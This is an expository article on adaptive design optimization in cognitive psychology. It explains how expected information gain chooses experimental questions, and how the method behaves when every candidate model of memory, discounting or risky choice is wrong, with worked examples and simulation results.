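# Adaptive design optimization in cognitive modeling when all candidate models are wrong

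## How an adaptive experiment chooses its next question

In adaptive design optimization (ADO), a computer program uses the answers so far to select each new question in an experiment. The experimenter gives the program a short list of candidate models. Each model is a formula that predicts the answer to a question, and each starts with some probability of being the true one. The program calculates how much each possible question is expected to narrow down the list, then selects the one expected to narrow it most. Psychologists use ADO to compare theories of forgetting, patience and risk-taking, and to measure individuals' traits in few trials. The calculation assumes that one of the candidate models is true. Statisticians say, following George Box, that all models are wrong, and it is far from obvious what ADO does when every candidate is wrong.

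The idea predates its use in psychology. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed ranking experiments by the information they should yield, and in 1979 José-Miguel Bernardo grounded the proposal in decision theory (*Optimal experimental design*, 2024). Kim, Pitt and colleagues (2014), in *A Hierarchical Adaptive Approach to Optimal Experimental Design*, also count Chernoff, Kiefer, and Box and Hill among the pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s, and note that machine learning uses essentially the same technique, called active learning. Jay Myung and Mark Pitt, psychologists at Ohio State University, applied design optimization to models of forgetting and of categorization in 2009. Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Design Optimization*, then set out a criterion for choosing between models. It is based on mutual information, a standard measure of how much one unknown quantity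 reveals about another.

### Why hand-picked questions separate models badly

In a memory retention experiment, a participant studies a list of words, does something distracting for t seconds, and then recalls as many of the words as possible. Over a century of research has given much the same picture: recall drops steeply at first and then levels off. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, compared three formulas that draw a curve of that shape:

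- power: p = a(t + 1)^(−b)
- exponential: p = ae^(−bt)
- hyperbolic: p = a/(1 + bt)

Here p is the probability of recalling a word after t seconds, a is the probability of recalling it immediately, and b sets how fast memory fades. Under the exponential model, p falls by the same fraction every second. Under the power and hyperbolic models, that fraction shrinks as the memory ages, so a small probability of recall persists for a long time.

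*Better data with fewer participants and trials* (Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues, 2009) shows why it is hard to choose a lag that separates the power and exponential models. If a and b were already known to within a narrow range, the power model might predict 10 to 20 correct answers out of 100 at a lag of 5 seconds and the exponential model 25 to 45, and anyone could find that lag by looking at a graph. But nobody knows a and b that well in advance. When the parameters vary over a realistic range, the two models make very similar predictions, and a graph no longer shows which lag to use.

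The same flexibility makes a good fit weak evidence. In *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004) complain that psychologists typically judge a model by how well it fits the observed data, with little thought for what other data it could also have fitted. They propose generating artificial data from model A, fitting model B to them, and then doing the reverse. If B fits A's data about as well as A does, the experiment could not have distinguished the models, whatever the participants did.

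Experimenters have tried to decide between retention models by collecting more data. They tested more people, measured memory at eight intervals instead of five, and repeated the study with other materials and populations, but according to Cavagnaro and colleagues, none of this produced decisive or even consistent evidence for one model. In *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024) observe that most experiments are still designed by intuition and convention, and that in some areas researchers ran many experiments before noticing that their models made the same predictions under certain conditions.

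Some direct evidence suggests that experts choose designs badly. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study by Balietti and colleagues, who asked experts in economics and behavioral science to set two variables of an economic game so that the rival models' predictions would differ as much as possible. The experts' design cost more and was less informative than the one a computer found. The same paper notes that optimization cannot make an experiment informative if the data are very noisy under every design, and that it adds little if a hand-made design already separates a few simple models almost perfectly.

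### Patience and risk

Delay discounting is one of two other tasks that recur in the ADO literature. People choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and the models describe how a reward's value falls as the delay grows. For a reward R after a delay t, exponential discounting gives a present value of R·δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1, so every week of waiting removes the same proportion of the value. Hyperbolic discounting gives R/(1 + kt), so each further week removes a smaller proportion than the week before. Hyperbolic discounting is still the dominant description, though *On the Functional Form of Temporal Discounting* (Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues, 2016) reports no consensus on which of the many proposed formulas is most accurate.

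The question that best separates two models depends on the person answering it. Suppose that someone values $100 in ten weeks at $50 today. The exponential model fits this with δ of about 0.933 and the hyperbolic model with k of 0.1, so no question about a ten-week wait can separate them. At forty weeks, however, the $100 is worth $6.25 today under the exponential model and $20 under the hyperbolic model. If this person is offered $12 today or $100 in forty weeks, the exponential model predicts taking the $12 and the hyperbolic model predicts waiting. For a far more patient person, with k of 0.01 and the models again matched at ten weeks, the later reward is worth about $68 under the exponential model and $71 under the hyperbolic model. Both models then predict waiting, so the same question can't separate them. An adaptive experiment can first find out roughly how patient the participant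 is, instead of relying on one list of questions for everyone.

Experiments on risky choice ask people to choose between two gambles. If a gamble pays x with probability p and otherwise a smaller amount y, and neither is a loss, expected utility theory values it at p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y), where u is a curve that translates money into satisfaction. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, values it at w(p)·v(x) + (1 − w(p))·v(y). Here v plays the role of u, and w adjusts the probabilities, typically overweighting small ones and underweighting large ones. (The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains.) If w(p) = p, the two formulas coincide for gambles like this one, so cumulative prospect theory can reproduce anything that expected utility theory predicts about them. An experiment can therefore distinguish the theories only with gambles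 for which adjusting the probabilities changes the prediction.

People do not always give the same answer to such questions, so a model of choice also needs a rule that turns the difference in value between two options into a probability of choosing each. That rule is an assumption of the model, and it can be wrong even when the formula for value is right.

### The loop

An ADO experiment begins with priors, the probabilities that the experimenter assigns before seeing data. Each model m gets a probability p(m), usually the same for all models, and each setting of the parameters θ within a model also gets a probability. For their retention experiment with people, Cavagnaro and colleagues based the parameter priors on an earlier study, matching the average and spread of its participants' individual best-fitting values.

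The program then scores every available design d, which in a retention experiment means every lag or set of lags. For choosing between models the score is

I(M;Y|d) = H(M) − H(M|Y,d)

M stands for the unknown identity of the true model and Y for the answer that the participant has yet to give. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: −Σ p(m) log p(m), which is zero when one model has all the probability and greatest when all are equally probable. In words, the score is the present uncertainty about which model is true, minus the uncertainty that should remain, on average, once the answer is in. This is the expected information gain, or mutual information utility. It can equally take the form

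I(M;Y|d) = Σ_m p(m) Σ_y p(y|m,d) · log[p(m|y,d) / p(m)]

The logarithm on the right compares the probability of model m after answer y with its probability before, so it is positive when the answer makes m more probable and negative when it makes m less probable. The inner sum averages this over the answers that m predicts, and the outer sum averages over the models, each weighted by its current probability. The term p(y|m,d) is itself an average over all the parameter settings of model m, weighted by their prior. The score is also equal to the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from posterior to prior, which measures how far the answer is expected to move the experimenter's beliefs. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives this interpretation for parameters, and it carries over to models.

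The program picks the design with the highest score, which covers only the next trial. The participant answers, and Bayes' rule updates both layers. Within each model, parameter settings gain weight if they made the actual answer probable. The odds between two models are multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities the models gave to the answer after averaging over their parameters. The posterior becomes the prior for the next trial, and this repeats until the experimenter's stopping rule is met.

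For a long time the main obstacle was computation, because the averages rarely have a closed form and the program has to recompute them for every candidate design. Cavagnaro and colleagues used a method from statistics that turns the search into a simulation. The computer draws designs at random so that better ones come up more often, and the best design is the one around which the draws cluster. Kim and colleagues add that parallel computing has made it feasible in some problems to instead evaluate a grid of possibilities while the participant waits.

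### One step by hand

In an invented example, the two candidate models have no free parameters. Model A predicts that a participant recalls a given word with probability 0.80 after 5 seconds and 0.30 after 35 seconds. Model B predicts 0.60 and 0.10 at the same lags. Each model starts with a probability of 0.50, and the experimenter can test one word at either lag. The predictions differ by 0.20 at both lags, so the size of the difference gives no reason to prefer either lag.

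At 35 seconds, the chance of recall averaged over the two models is 0.20. If the participant recalls the word, the probability of A rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If not, it falls to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.90), or about 0.44. The table gives these quantities for both lags, along with the entropy remaining after each answer, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Lag | Answer | Chance of this answer | Probability of A afterwards | Uncertainty left (nats) |
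|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | recalled | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.6829 |
| 5 s | forgotten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.6365 |
| 35 s | recalled | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.5623 |
| 35 s | forgotten | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.6853 |

The uncertainty at the start is ln 2, or 0.6931 nats. The expected gains are therefore

- at 5 seconds: 0.6931 − (0.70 × 0.6829 + 0.30 × 0.6365) = 0.024 nats
- at 35 seconds: 0.6931 − (0.20 × 0.5623 + 0.80 × 0.6853) = 0.032 nats

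ADO tests at 35 seconds because a recalled word there would shift the odds between the models more than either outcome at 5 seconds. The probability of recall at 35 seconds is 0.30 under A and 0.10 under B, so a recalled word triples the odds in favor of A. At 5 seconds, a recalled word multiplies those odds by only 1.33, and a forgotten one halves them. If the participant recalls the word at 35 seconds, the probability of A rises to 0.75 and that of B falls to 0.25, and ADO starts its next calculation from these values.

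About four fifths of the expected gain at 35 seconds comes from an answer that should turn up only one time in five. That frequency is a forecast from A, B and the even prior odds, made without any data. If real participants recall words at that lag more or less often than this, the true value of the test differs from the one the program computed.

When the models have free parameters, the calculation is the same but takes more computation. Cavagnaro and colleagues simulated a participant whose memory followed an exponential curve and used ADO to decide between the power and exponential models, with 30 yes-or-no observations at each stage.

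| Stage | Lag chosen | Correct out of 30 | Probability of the exponential model: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 s | 7 | 0.50, 0.35 |
| 2 | 96.4 s | 0 | 0.35, 0.70 |
| 3 | 96.8 s | 0 | 0.70, 0.98 |
| 4 | 4.3 s | 12 | 0.98, above 0.999 |

The first batch of data favored the wrong model. The program then chose a lag of more than a minute and a half, where an exponential curve is close to zero but a power curve should still be noticeably above it. The next two batches contained no correct answers, and the data then favored the exponential model. Few experimenters would use 60 of their first 90 observations at a lag where the participant remembers nothing. The choice worked here because the simulated memory was exponential.

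### Choosing a model and measuring a person

Much of the applied work with ADO instead uses a single model and estimates its parameters for a particular person, such as how steeply a patient discounts the future or how sensitive an eye is to contrast. The score then becomes I(Θ;Y|d), the information that the answer is expected to give about the parameters Θ, and the rest of the loop is unchanged. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes a procedure that chooses each trial's stimulus during the experiment to reduce uncertainty about the parameters as much as possible. According to *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), expected information gain is the dominant criterion for adaptive design in the behavioral sciences.

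A question that serves one aim can be useless for the other. In the discounting example, an offer of about $50 today against $100 in ten weeks measures that person's impatience well, because the answer depends on small differences in δ or k, but it doesn't help determine which formula is right.

Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, also point out a technical difference between estimating parameters and choosing a model. In estimation, each hypothesis is a single parameter value, and the probability it gives to a given answer to a given question stays the same throughout the experiment. A hypothesis in model selection is a whole family of curves, and its predictions average over those curves according to their current probabilities, so they shift as data come in. The predictions also depend on the prior over parameters, which the experimenter may have chosen with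 little thought because the goal was not to estimate them.

### Four ways for the assumptions to fail

In an ordinary experiment, a wrong model spoils the analysis, but a colleague with a better model can reanalyze the data. An adaptive experiment uses the model both to draw conclusions and to decide which data to collect, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) traces the problem to the score itself. The model's predictions determine both what each answer would mean and how often each answer should occur, so a wrong model can favor designs that turn out to be much less informative than it predicts. Bernardo's justification for the criterion covers only the case in which the data come from the assumed model at some setting of its parameters.

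That condition can break down in four ways, and they differ in how much of the method they leave standing.

A misinformative prior looks like the mildest form of misspecification. The right model is among the candidates, but the prior on its parameters does not match the people who take the test. This happens, for example, when a clinic borrows its prior from university students and then tests patients who discount the future far more steeply. Sloman and colleagues explain that the score is the information an experimenter would gain on average over many repetitions of the experiment only when the prior matches the population. Even without a match, data can in principle reveal the truth if the prior gave it any weight. The danger is greater than it looks when choosing between models, because the Bayes factor averages over the same faulty prior.

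People may also differ from one another or change during the test. The framework of Sloman and colleagues lets parameters vary between participants but holds them constant within each participant, so it assumes no effect from tiredness, practice or a change of strategy. Some experiments also assume that participants don't differ from one another. In the retention study by Cavagnaro and colleagues, each of the five stages of an experiment used a new participant, and the posterior from one person became the prior for the next. Kim and colleagues account for differences between people by adding a second level to the model, which describes the population and is updated after every session, but this doesn't account for changes within a session.

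The assumed noise may be wrong while the underlying curve is right. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, study two versions of this problem, an incorrect noise distribution and outliers. In one demonstration, a program tries to locate two signal-emitting objects by choosing where to measure. With clean data it finds both. When each reading has some chance of being corrupt and the model does not allow for this, the program explores the wrong places and finds neither. Barlas and colleagues count this as misspecification, which is formally correct because no parameter setting reproduces the full pattern of responses, but the psychologist's question of which curve describes forgetting still has a correct answer among the candidates. Noise is harder to separate from the curve when responses are yes or no. A participant who sometimes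 guesses right raises the recall rate itself, and at a lag of 96 seconds a few lucky guesses would look just like the tail of a power curve.

Finally, all the candidate models may have the wrong formula. Tang and colleagues define misspecification as the case where no setting of the parameters lets the model class reproduce the true relation between question and average answer. A researcher may have left out a variable that matters or chosen a family of curves that can't fit the shape of the data, and sometimes, as Barlas and colleagues note, the simplification is deliberate. Many methods called robust design do not address this case, because they still assume that the truth lies somewhere in a known set of candidates. Wrong noise or a changing participant can also make every candidate false as a full account of the responses, but one of them may still have the right formula. When none does,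 a better prior, a more realistic account of noise or a steadier participant would not help. The probabilities of the models still have to add up to one after every trial, and the program still selects questions by how well they should reveal which of its models is true.

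## What theory predicts when no candidate is true

Even when every candidate model is wrong, Bayesian updating usually moves nearly all the probability to one of them as data accumulate. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that this is generally the model whose predictions are closest to the true distribution of the data, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In an adaptive experiment, which model is closest can depend on the questions the program selects.

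### The closest wrong model

Suppose that a participant really recalls a word with probability q at some lag, and that a model puts this probability at r. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the model at that lag is

q·log(q/r) + (1 − q)·log[(1 − q)/(1 − r)]

This measures how much better the true probabilities predict each answer than the model does, on average and on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when r equals q and grows as r moves away from q.

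Each answer multiplies the odds between two models by a Bayes factor, so the logarithm of the odds moves in steps. The average step is the difference between the two models' divergences. If model A has the smaller divergence, the steps favor A on average, and over many trials the odds for A grow without limit, even if A is false.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up on a limited set of parameter values. That set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior may keep shifting among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to much more flexible models and showed that the posterior concentrates near the points allowed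 by the prior that have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence.

When two candidate models are equally wrong, the odds between them may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only two candidate models give heads a probability of 1/4 and 3/4 and start at even odds. Each head triples the odds in favor of the second model and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the gap between the numbers of heads and tails. In 100 tosses that gap is 10 or more over a third of the time, which gives one of the models odds of at least 59,000 to 1. Further tosses can shift the odds to favor the other model.

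### The choice of questions can change the winner

The data from an adaptive experiment are not a plain random sample. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, cover this situation. They are economists, and their subject is someone who acts repeatedly and interprets the consequences through a model that may be wrong. For an experiment, read "design" for action and "answer" for consequence. The quantity that decides the outcome is then

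K(m) = Σ_d s(d) · D(m,d)

where D(m,d) is the divergence between the truth and model m at design d, and s(d) is the fraction of trials so far that used design d. The posterior concentrates on models for which K is close to its minimum. This holds for any rule that picks the next design from current beliefs, provided that there are finitely many designs and the true response probabilities stay fixed. "Closest" therefore means closest on average over the questions actually asked.

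The example with two lags shows how much this can matter. Model A predicts recall of 0.80 at 5 seconds and 0.30 at 35 seconds, and model B predicts 0.60 and 0.10. Suppose both models are wrong and the true rates are 0.76 and 0.15.

| Lag | True recall | Divergence of A | Divergence of B | Average change in log odds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.76 | 0.0048 | 0.0571 | 0.052 toward A |
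| 35 s | 0.15 | 0.0611 | 0.0122 | 0.049 toward B |

If the models start at even odds, 100 trials at 5 seconds give odds of about 186 to 1 for A, and 100 trials at 35 seconds give about 132 to 1 for B. With 50 trials at each lag, the odds are only about 1.2 to 1 for A. In the long run, B wins if more than about 52 percent of the trials are at 35 seconds; otherwise A wins.

The 35-second lag has a higher expected information gain than the 5-second lag whether the program favors A, favors B or holds them at even odds. The advantage is about 11 percent when the program is nearly certain of A and about 68 percent when it is nearly certain of B. ADO therefore runs every trial at 35 seconds, and it reports B.

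Conventional designs can also produce this result. An experimenter who ran every trial at 35 seconds would conclude that B is right, and one who preferred short lags would conclude that A is. But the experimenter chooses the mix of lags openly, whereas an ADO program derives it from the models under test.

These odds are exponentials of the expected log odds. They describe a participant who recalls words at exactly the true rates, 76 out of 100 at 5 seconds or 15 out of 100 at 35 seconds. Real results would vary. If a participant happened to recall 20 out of 100 words at 35 seconds, the odds would favor A by about 6 to 1. About one run in six would favor A after 100 trials at that lag, and fewer than one in 500 would after 1,000 trials.

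The example also leaves out free parameters. Real candidates have parameters that are fitted to data from the lags the program samples, which changes the size of the effect. A power curve with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 and an exponential curve with a = 0.9 and b of about 0.051 both predict a recall rate of 0.15 at 35 seconds. Trials at that lag alone could barely distinguish the two formulas, so a program comparing them would have to test other lags. At 5 seconds, the same curves predict recall rates of 0.37 and 0.70, while the true rate is 0.76. Flexible models can fit the sampled region well and still be badly wrong outside it. Simulations are needed to determine how much this matters in a real experiment.

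Other rules for choosing questions would produce other patterns. If a program tested at 35 seconds whenever A was ahead and at 5 seconds whenever B was ahead, each answer would on average count against the current leader. The odds would never settle, but the share of trials at 35 seconds would settle at about 52 percent. Under the opposite rule, answers would tend to favor the leader, and which model ends up near certainty would depend on early luck. Esponda and colleagues analyze both possibilities in general terms, covering actions that never converge although their frequencies do, and processes with more than one possible resting point.

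Occasional exploration helps less than one might expect. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) distinguish between errors caused by trying too few actions and errors caused by a wrong model. In one of their examples, a monopolist sets prices, observes sales and fits a straight line to demand that may be curved. The best-fitting line depends on the prices charged, even if the monopolist keeps experimenting. In the memory example, moving one trial in ten to a 5-second lag would slow convergence on B by only about a fifth. To change the result, the share of trials at each lag would have to change enough for the weighted average to favor a different model.

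### Why the program raises no alarm

The program's output would look normal. After the 100 trials at 35 seconds, with 15 words recalled, B has a probability of 0.992 and A has 0.008. These probabilities must add up to one because Bayes' rule divides each model's prior times likelihood by the total for all the candidates. If both models predict an answer badly, this division removes the evidence that both did badly and keeps only the ratio between them.

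The expected information gain doesn't help either, because the program calculates it from the same two models. With B's probability at 0.992, the predicted gain from another trial at 35 seconds is about 0.001 nats, compared with 0.032 at the start. An experimenter who had planned to stop once a model reached 99 percent would stop here. But the fall in expected gain means only that, if either A or B were true, there would be little left to learn about which one.

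The score is also no higher for a more varied set of questions. Tang and colleagues point out that expected information gain has no term for how well the chosen designs represent the situations to which the conclusions should apply. In the example, the program has no information about which lags matter to the researcher. Someone who cares about both lags equally should slightly prefer A, whose average divergence is 0.033 against 0.035 for B, but someone who cares only about memory after half a minute should prefer B.

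One response is to make the score more pessimistic. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of design as a game in which the experimenter moves first. An imaginary opponent, "nature," then shifts the true process away from the experimenter's model, within a fixed limit, to make the design less informative. This allows for truths outside the model, but someone has to choose the limit. *Optimal experimental design* lists how to set such limits, and how to relate them to what the experimenter knows about the model's faults, as unsolved problems for robust methods.

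### On the list or off it

Statisticians have names for these situations. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, take them from a 1994 textbook by Bernardo and Adrian Smith. A problem is M-closed if the true model is on the list, though nobody knows which one it is. It is M-open if the researchers know that the true model is not on the list but cannot write it down, perhaps because they lack the time or the expertise. (In an intermediate case, M-complete, they have a better model in hand but work with simpler ones for convenience.)

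A posterior probability of 0.992 for model B can be the probability that B is true only if the problem is M-closed. In an M-open problem, the researchers already know that B is false. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) calls the M-closed assumption often strongly unrealistic, and a list of two or three forgetting curves seems unlikely to be an exception. ADO's calculation nevertheless assumes that one of the candidates is true, even if the experimenter doesn't believe it.

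*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges a perceived tension between knowing that every model on the list is false and giving each one a prior probability, but assumes that users are comfortable assigning these probabilities. It also cites the statistician Edward George's argument that averaging several wrong models can predict better than selecting one, because the average is itself a model that was not on the original list.

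That argument holds while the probabilities remain spread out. But Yao and colleagues note that with more data, Bayesian averaging normally puts all the weight on the model with the smallest divergence, and the benefit of mixing disappears. They recommend stacking, which sets the weights so that the mixture predicts each observation as well as possible from the others. With many trials split evenly between the two lags, stacking would give A a weight of about 0.49. The mixture would predict recall of 0.70 and 0.20, and neither model would be chosen over the other.

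But stacking also uses only data from the lags tested, so it cannot make up for missing trials at other lags. If every trial is at 35 seconds, the best weight on A is 0.25, which reproduces the true rate of 0.15 at that lag. At 5 seconds, this mixture predicts 0.65, while the true rate is 0.76.

### When a ranking of wrong models is useful

The usual defense of ADO is that a scientist may still want to know which of the available models is best, even if all of them are wrong. Barlas and colleagues make the underlying point about parameters, which is that even in a wrong model, some values capture aspects of the real process better than others. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) states more formally that Bayesian inference with a wrong model is still coherent inference about the parameter values that minimize the divergence from the truth.

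The defense succeeds when one candidate is closest at every available design. K is a weighted average, so a model with the smallest divergence at every lag also has the smallest average, whatever the weights. In the example, A is closer at 5 seconds if the true recall rate there is above about 0.71, and closer at 35 seconds if the true rate there is above about 0.19. If the true rates were 0.76 and 0.25, both models would still be wrong, but A would be closer overall with any mix of lags. ADO would also identify A faster by favoring 35 seconds, because each trial there would add 0.086 to the log odds for A on average, compared with 0.052 at 5 seconds.

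Some evidence suggests that this happens with realistic models. In *Adaptive Design Optimization for Model Discrimination under Model Misspecification*, Sun (2012) generated data from retention models that were not among the candidates, and ADO favored the candidate whose predictions were most similar to the generating model's.

The defense fails when the ranking changes from one design to another, as it does with true rates of 0.76 and 0.15. Which model is better then depends on how much each lag matters, and someone has to decide that. The target in *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* also depends on the set of designs, which is part of its definition. If the program picks those designs, it helps define the target of its own posterior. An experimenter can avoid this by stating a target distribution in advance. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to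 active learning bias* defines the best-fitting model in this way, as the one with the smallest expected loss over the situations the researcher wants to predict.

Nobody can verify from the candidate models alone that one of them is closest at every lag, because that depends on the true response rates, including those at lags the program has not tried.

### Checking a model against the data

A model's posterior probability is relative to the other candidates, so it can be high even when every candidate fails a check of absolute fit, which compares a model's predictions with the data.

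Suppose the program runs 400 trials at 35 seconds and the participant recalls 60 words. A predicts 120 recalled words and B predicts 40, and the odds are about 300 million to 1 in favor of B. But B's prediction has a standard deviation of 6, so the result is more than three standard deviations too high, and B fails as a description of the participant's memory. ADO calculates the odds but does not check whether B fits the data.

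Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that much of the learning in applied statistics happens through checks like this. They describe a "Bayesian principal-agent problem." The agent is the idealized Bayesian reasoner, now often a piece of software, which assumes that some setting of the parameters is exactly true. The principal is the scientist, who does not believe this and has to supervise the agent. In ADO, the agent also determines what data the scientist collects.

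Their own research on American voting is an example. They first fitted a model in which higher income raised the chance of voting Republican by the same amount in every state (on the model's scale). Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed this was wrong. Once they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. When they later extended the second model to ethnic groups, it didn't fit either, so they expanded it again.

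Gelman and Shalizi also concede that, with enough data, an analyst could reject any model now in use in social science. A failed check is therefore not much of a discovery unless the pattern of errors suggests what to change. In the memory example, the true recall rate falls by 0.61 between the two lags, while A and B both predict a fall of 0.50. An experimenter who saw this would know to look for a steeper curve, which is more useful than learning that B beats A.

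Seeing it requires trials at both lags, and ADO chooses only one. Even the check on B is inconclusive after 100 trials at 35 seconds. B predicts 10 recalled words and the participant recalls 15, but if B were true, a result at least that high would occur about 7 percent of the time. At 5 seconds, B predicts 60 out of 100 and the participant would typically recall 76, which is more than three standard deviations above the prediction. B's error is easiest to detect at the lag that ADO never chooses, so an experimenter who wants to check the winning model has to reserve some trials and choose their lags without ADO.

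## Simulations of fitting a single wrong model

In a simulation, the experimenter specifies the true process and so knows exactly how well the best version of a wrong model could have done. Sabina Sloman, Daniel Oppenheimer, Stephen Broomell and Cosma Shalizi used simulations to measure the harm adaptive questioning does when the model is wrong. Their paper, *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, covers the simplest case, estimating the parameters of a single model. They compared adaptive sampling by expected information gain with random sampling, which draws questions from the target distribution (the range of situations the experimenter wants to predict).

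### Measuring the damage

They score a fitted model by its risk, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to new answers, for questions drawn from the target distribution. Lower is better. The best-fitting model is the setting of the parameters with the lowest risk. Active learning bias (ALB) is then

ALB = (risk after adaptive sampling) / (risk of the best-fitting model) − 1

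An ALB of 0.2 means that the risk is 20 percent higher than the lowest risk this model can achieve. Any method has some excess risk after a few trials, so the important measure is how much remains after many. In practice, it was measured after 100 trials.

A second quantity describes how wrong the model is to begin with:

D_model = Σ_d g(d) · D(m*,d)

D_model is K from the theory of wrong models, calculated for the best-fitting model m*, but with each design weighted by its share g(d) of the target distribution instead of its share of the trials. It depends only on the model, the truth and the target, so no choice of designs can reduce it.

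### A straight line through a curve

In the first study, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues simulated data from quadratic curves, with x ranging from 0 to 100 and random noise with a standard deviation of 100. They fitted linear, quadratic and cubic models to these data in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 steps each. With the quadratic and cubic models, which can both reproduce a quadratic curve, adaptive sampling lowered the risk faster than random sampling, and both methods ended at the same level of risk. With the linear model, adaptive sampling ended with a higher risk than random sampling.

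A simple example shows why. The most precise way to estimate a straight line is to take half the observations at each end of the range, and maximizing expected information gain leads to this design in the long run. If the truth is y = 0.1x², a line fitted to observations at 0 and 100 is right at both ends but predicts 500 at 50, where the true value is 250. The best-fitting line for the whole range has the same slope but lies 167 lower. Averaged over the range, the squared error of the first line is about 33,300, six times that of the best-fitting line. With the study's noise level, this gives an ALB of about 0.22. Further observations at the two ends would only reduce the estimated uncertainty around the wrong line.

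In linear regression with a fixed noise level, the expected information gain depends on the form of the model, the prior and the assumed noise, but not on the answers, so the program could list all 100 questions before the first observation. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues had expected that a worse model would also lead to worse choices of questions. ALB did increase with D_model, both here and when they fitted quadratic models to cubic curves. But the choice of questions can't explain this increase, because the questions were the same however wrong the model was. An unrepresentative sample does more harm when the model is more misspecified, and the same pattern appeared when they restricted the sample in other ways.

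### Gambles

In most models of choice, the answers do affect which question comes next. The second study therefore simulated an experiment on risky choice with 200 randomly generated gambles. Each gamble offered a gain G with probability p and otherwise a loss L, and the simulated participant could take it or leave it. The fitted model was a simple version of expected utility theory with one free parameter, α:

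V = p·G^α − (1 − p)·|L|^α

The simulated choices came from cumulative prospect theory:

V = w(p)·G^α − w(1 − p)·Λ·|L|^α

As before, w adjusts the probabilities. Λ, which ranged from 1 to 2, is the extra weight on losses. In both cases the probability of taking the gamble is 1/(1 + e^(−V)).

For any α above zero, the fitted model assigns a positive value to an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10, so it predicts that the participant will accept the gamble more often than not. A participant with Λ of 1.8 assigns it a negative value, whatever α and w are, and usually declines. The model comes closest to this behavior when α is very small, which lowers the predicted probability of accepting to about one half but also makes the amounts at stake nearly irrelevant in every other gamble.

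Over 1,000 simulations of 100 choices each, adaptive sampling led to systematically higher risk than random sampling, measured on all 200 gambles. When expected utility theory was true, adaptive sampling showed no such bias and reached the best-fitting α faster. As in the regression study, greater misspecification generally meant greater ALB, but the relationship was looser.

This was a hard test for expected utility theory. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues used a version with a single parameter and fixed how closely choices follow values. Many models of choice estimate how closely they do so from the data, so a poor fit can at least appear as randomness in the choices. Sloman and colleagues leave such models to future work.

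### Assuming more noise

The results depended heavily on the fixed noise level. In further regression simulations, the models had a fixed noise standard deviation of 1,000, ten times the true value. The bias disappeared, and adaptive sampling ended at almost the same risk as random sampling.

The new noise assumption could have reduced the bias in two ways. It slightly changed which questions the program selected, and the new questions might have been better. It also broadened the model's predictions, which might have made the model less sensitive to where the data came from. To separate the two effects, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues kept the new noise assumption but used the questions chosen under the old one. The bias fell by nearly as much, so the broader predictions accounted for almost all of the reduction.

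They describe this as a reduction in misspecification, because the highest value of D_model fell from 4.44 to 1.85. But most of the remaining 1.85 comes from the exaggerated noise. A model with the right curve but ten times too much noise diverges from the truth by about 1.81 at every value of x. Only about 0.04 of the 1.85 comes from the wrong curve, compared with all of the 4.44 before. If D_model was already below about 1.8, the extra assumed noise made the model worse by this measure.

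In the example of y = 0.1x², assuming more noise hardly changes the fitted line unless the prior is strong, so observations at the two ends still produce a line that is 250 too high in the middle. Yet ALB falls from 0.22 to about 0.002, because errors of that size are penalized very little when the assumed noise is 1,000. The risk rises slightly, from 7.69 to 7.85, but for a steeper curve, y = 0.4x², it falls from 32.7 to 8.1. Assuming more noise therefore helps most when the model's predictions would otherwise be badly wrong and overconfident, but it leaves the estimates about as biased as before. This bias matters in a clinic, where the estimate may be the whole purpose of the test.

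The remedy also weakens the conclusions, as Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues acknowledge. In a regression, an experimenter who assumes ten times as much noise needs a hundred times as many observations to claim the same precision. People use adaptive designs to save observations, so this is a serious drawback if the model was nearly right.

The remedy also does not always remove the bias. It did in the gambling study, where the broader model predicted that a participant would accept a gamble with V = 2 55 percent of the time instead of 88 percent. A third problem had yes-or-no answers, and the model assumed that the log odds were linear when they were quadratic. Assuming more noise in that problem reduced the bias at every step but never eliminated it. The paper also suggests testing for misspecification, reserving some trials for exploration, or using more flexible models such as Gaussian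 processes, whose parameters are often harder to interpret.

### When only the noise is wrong

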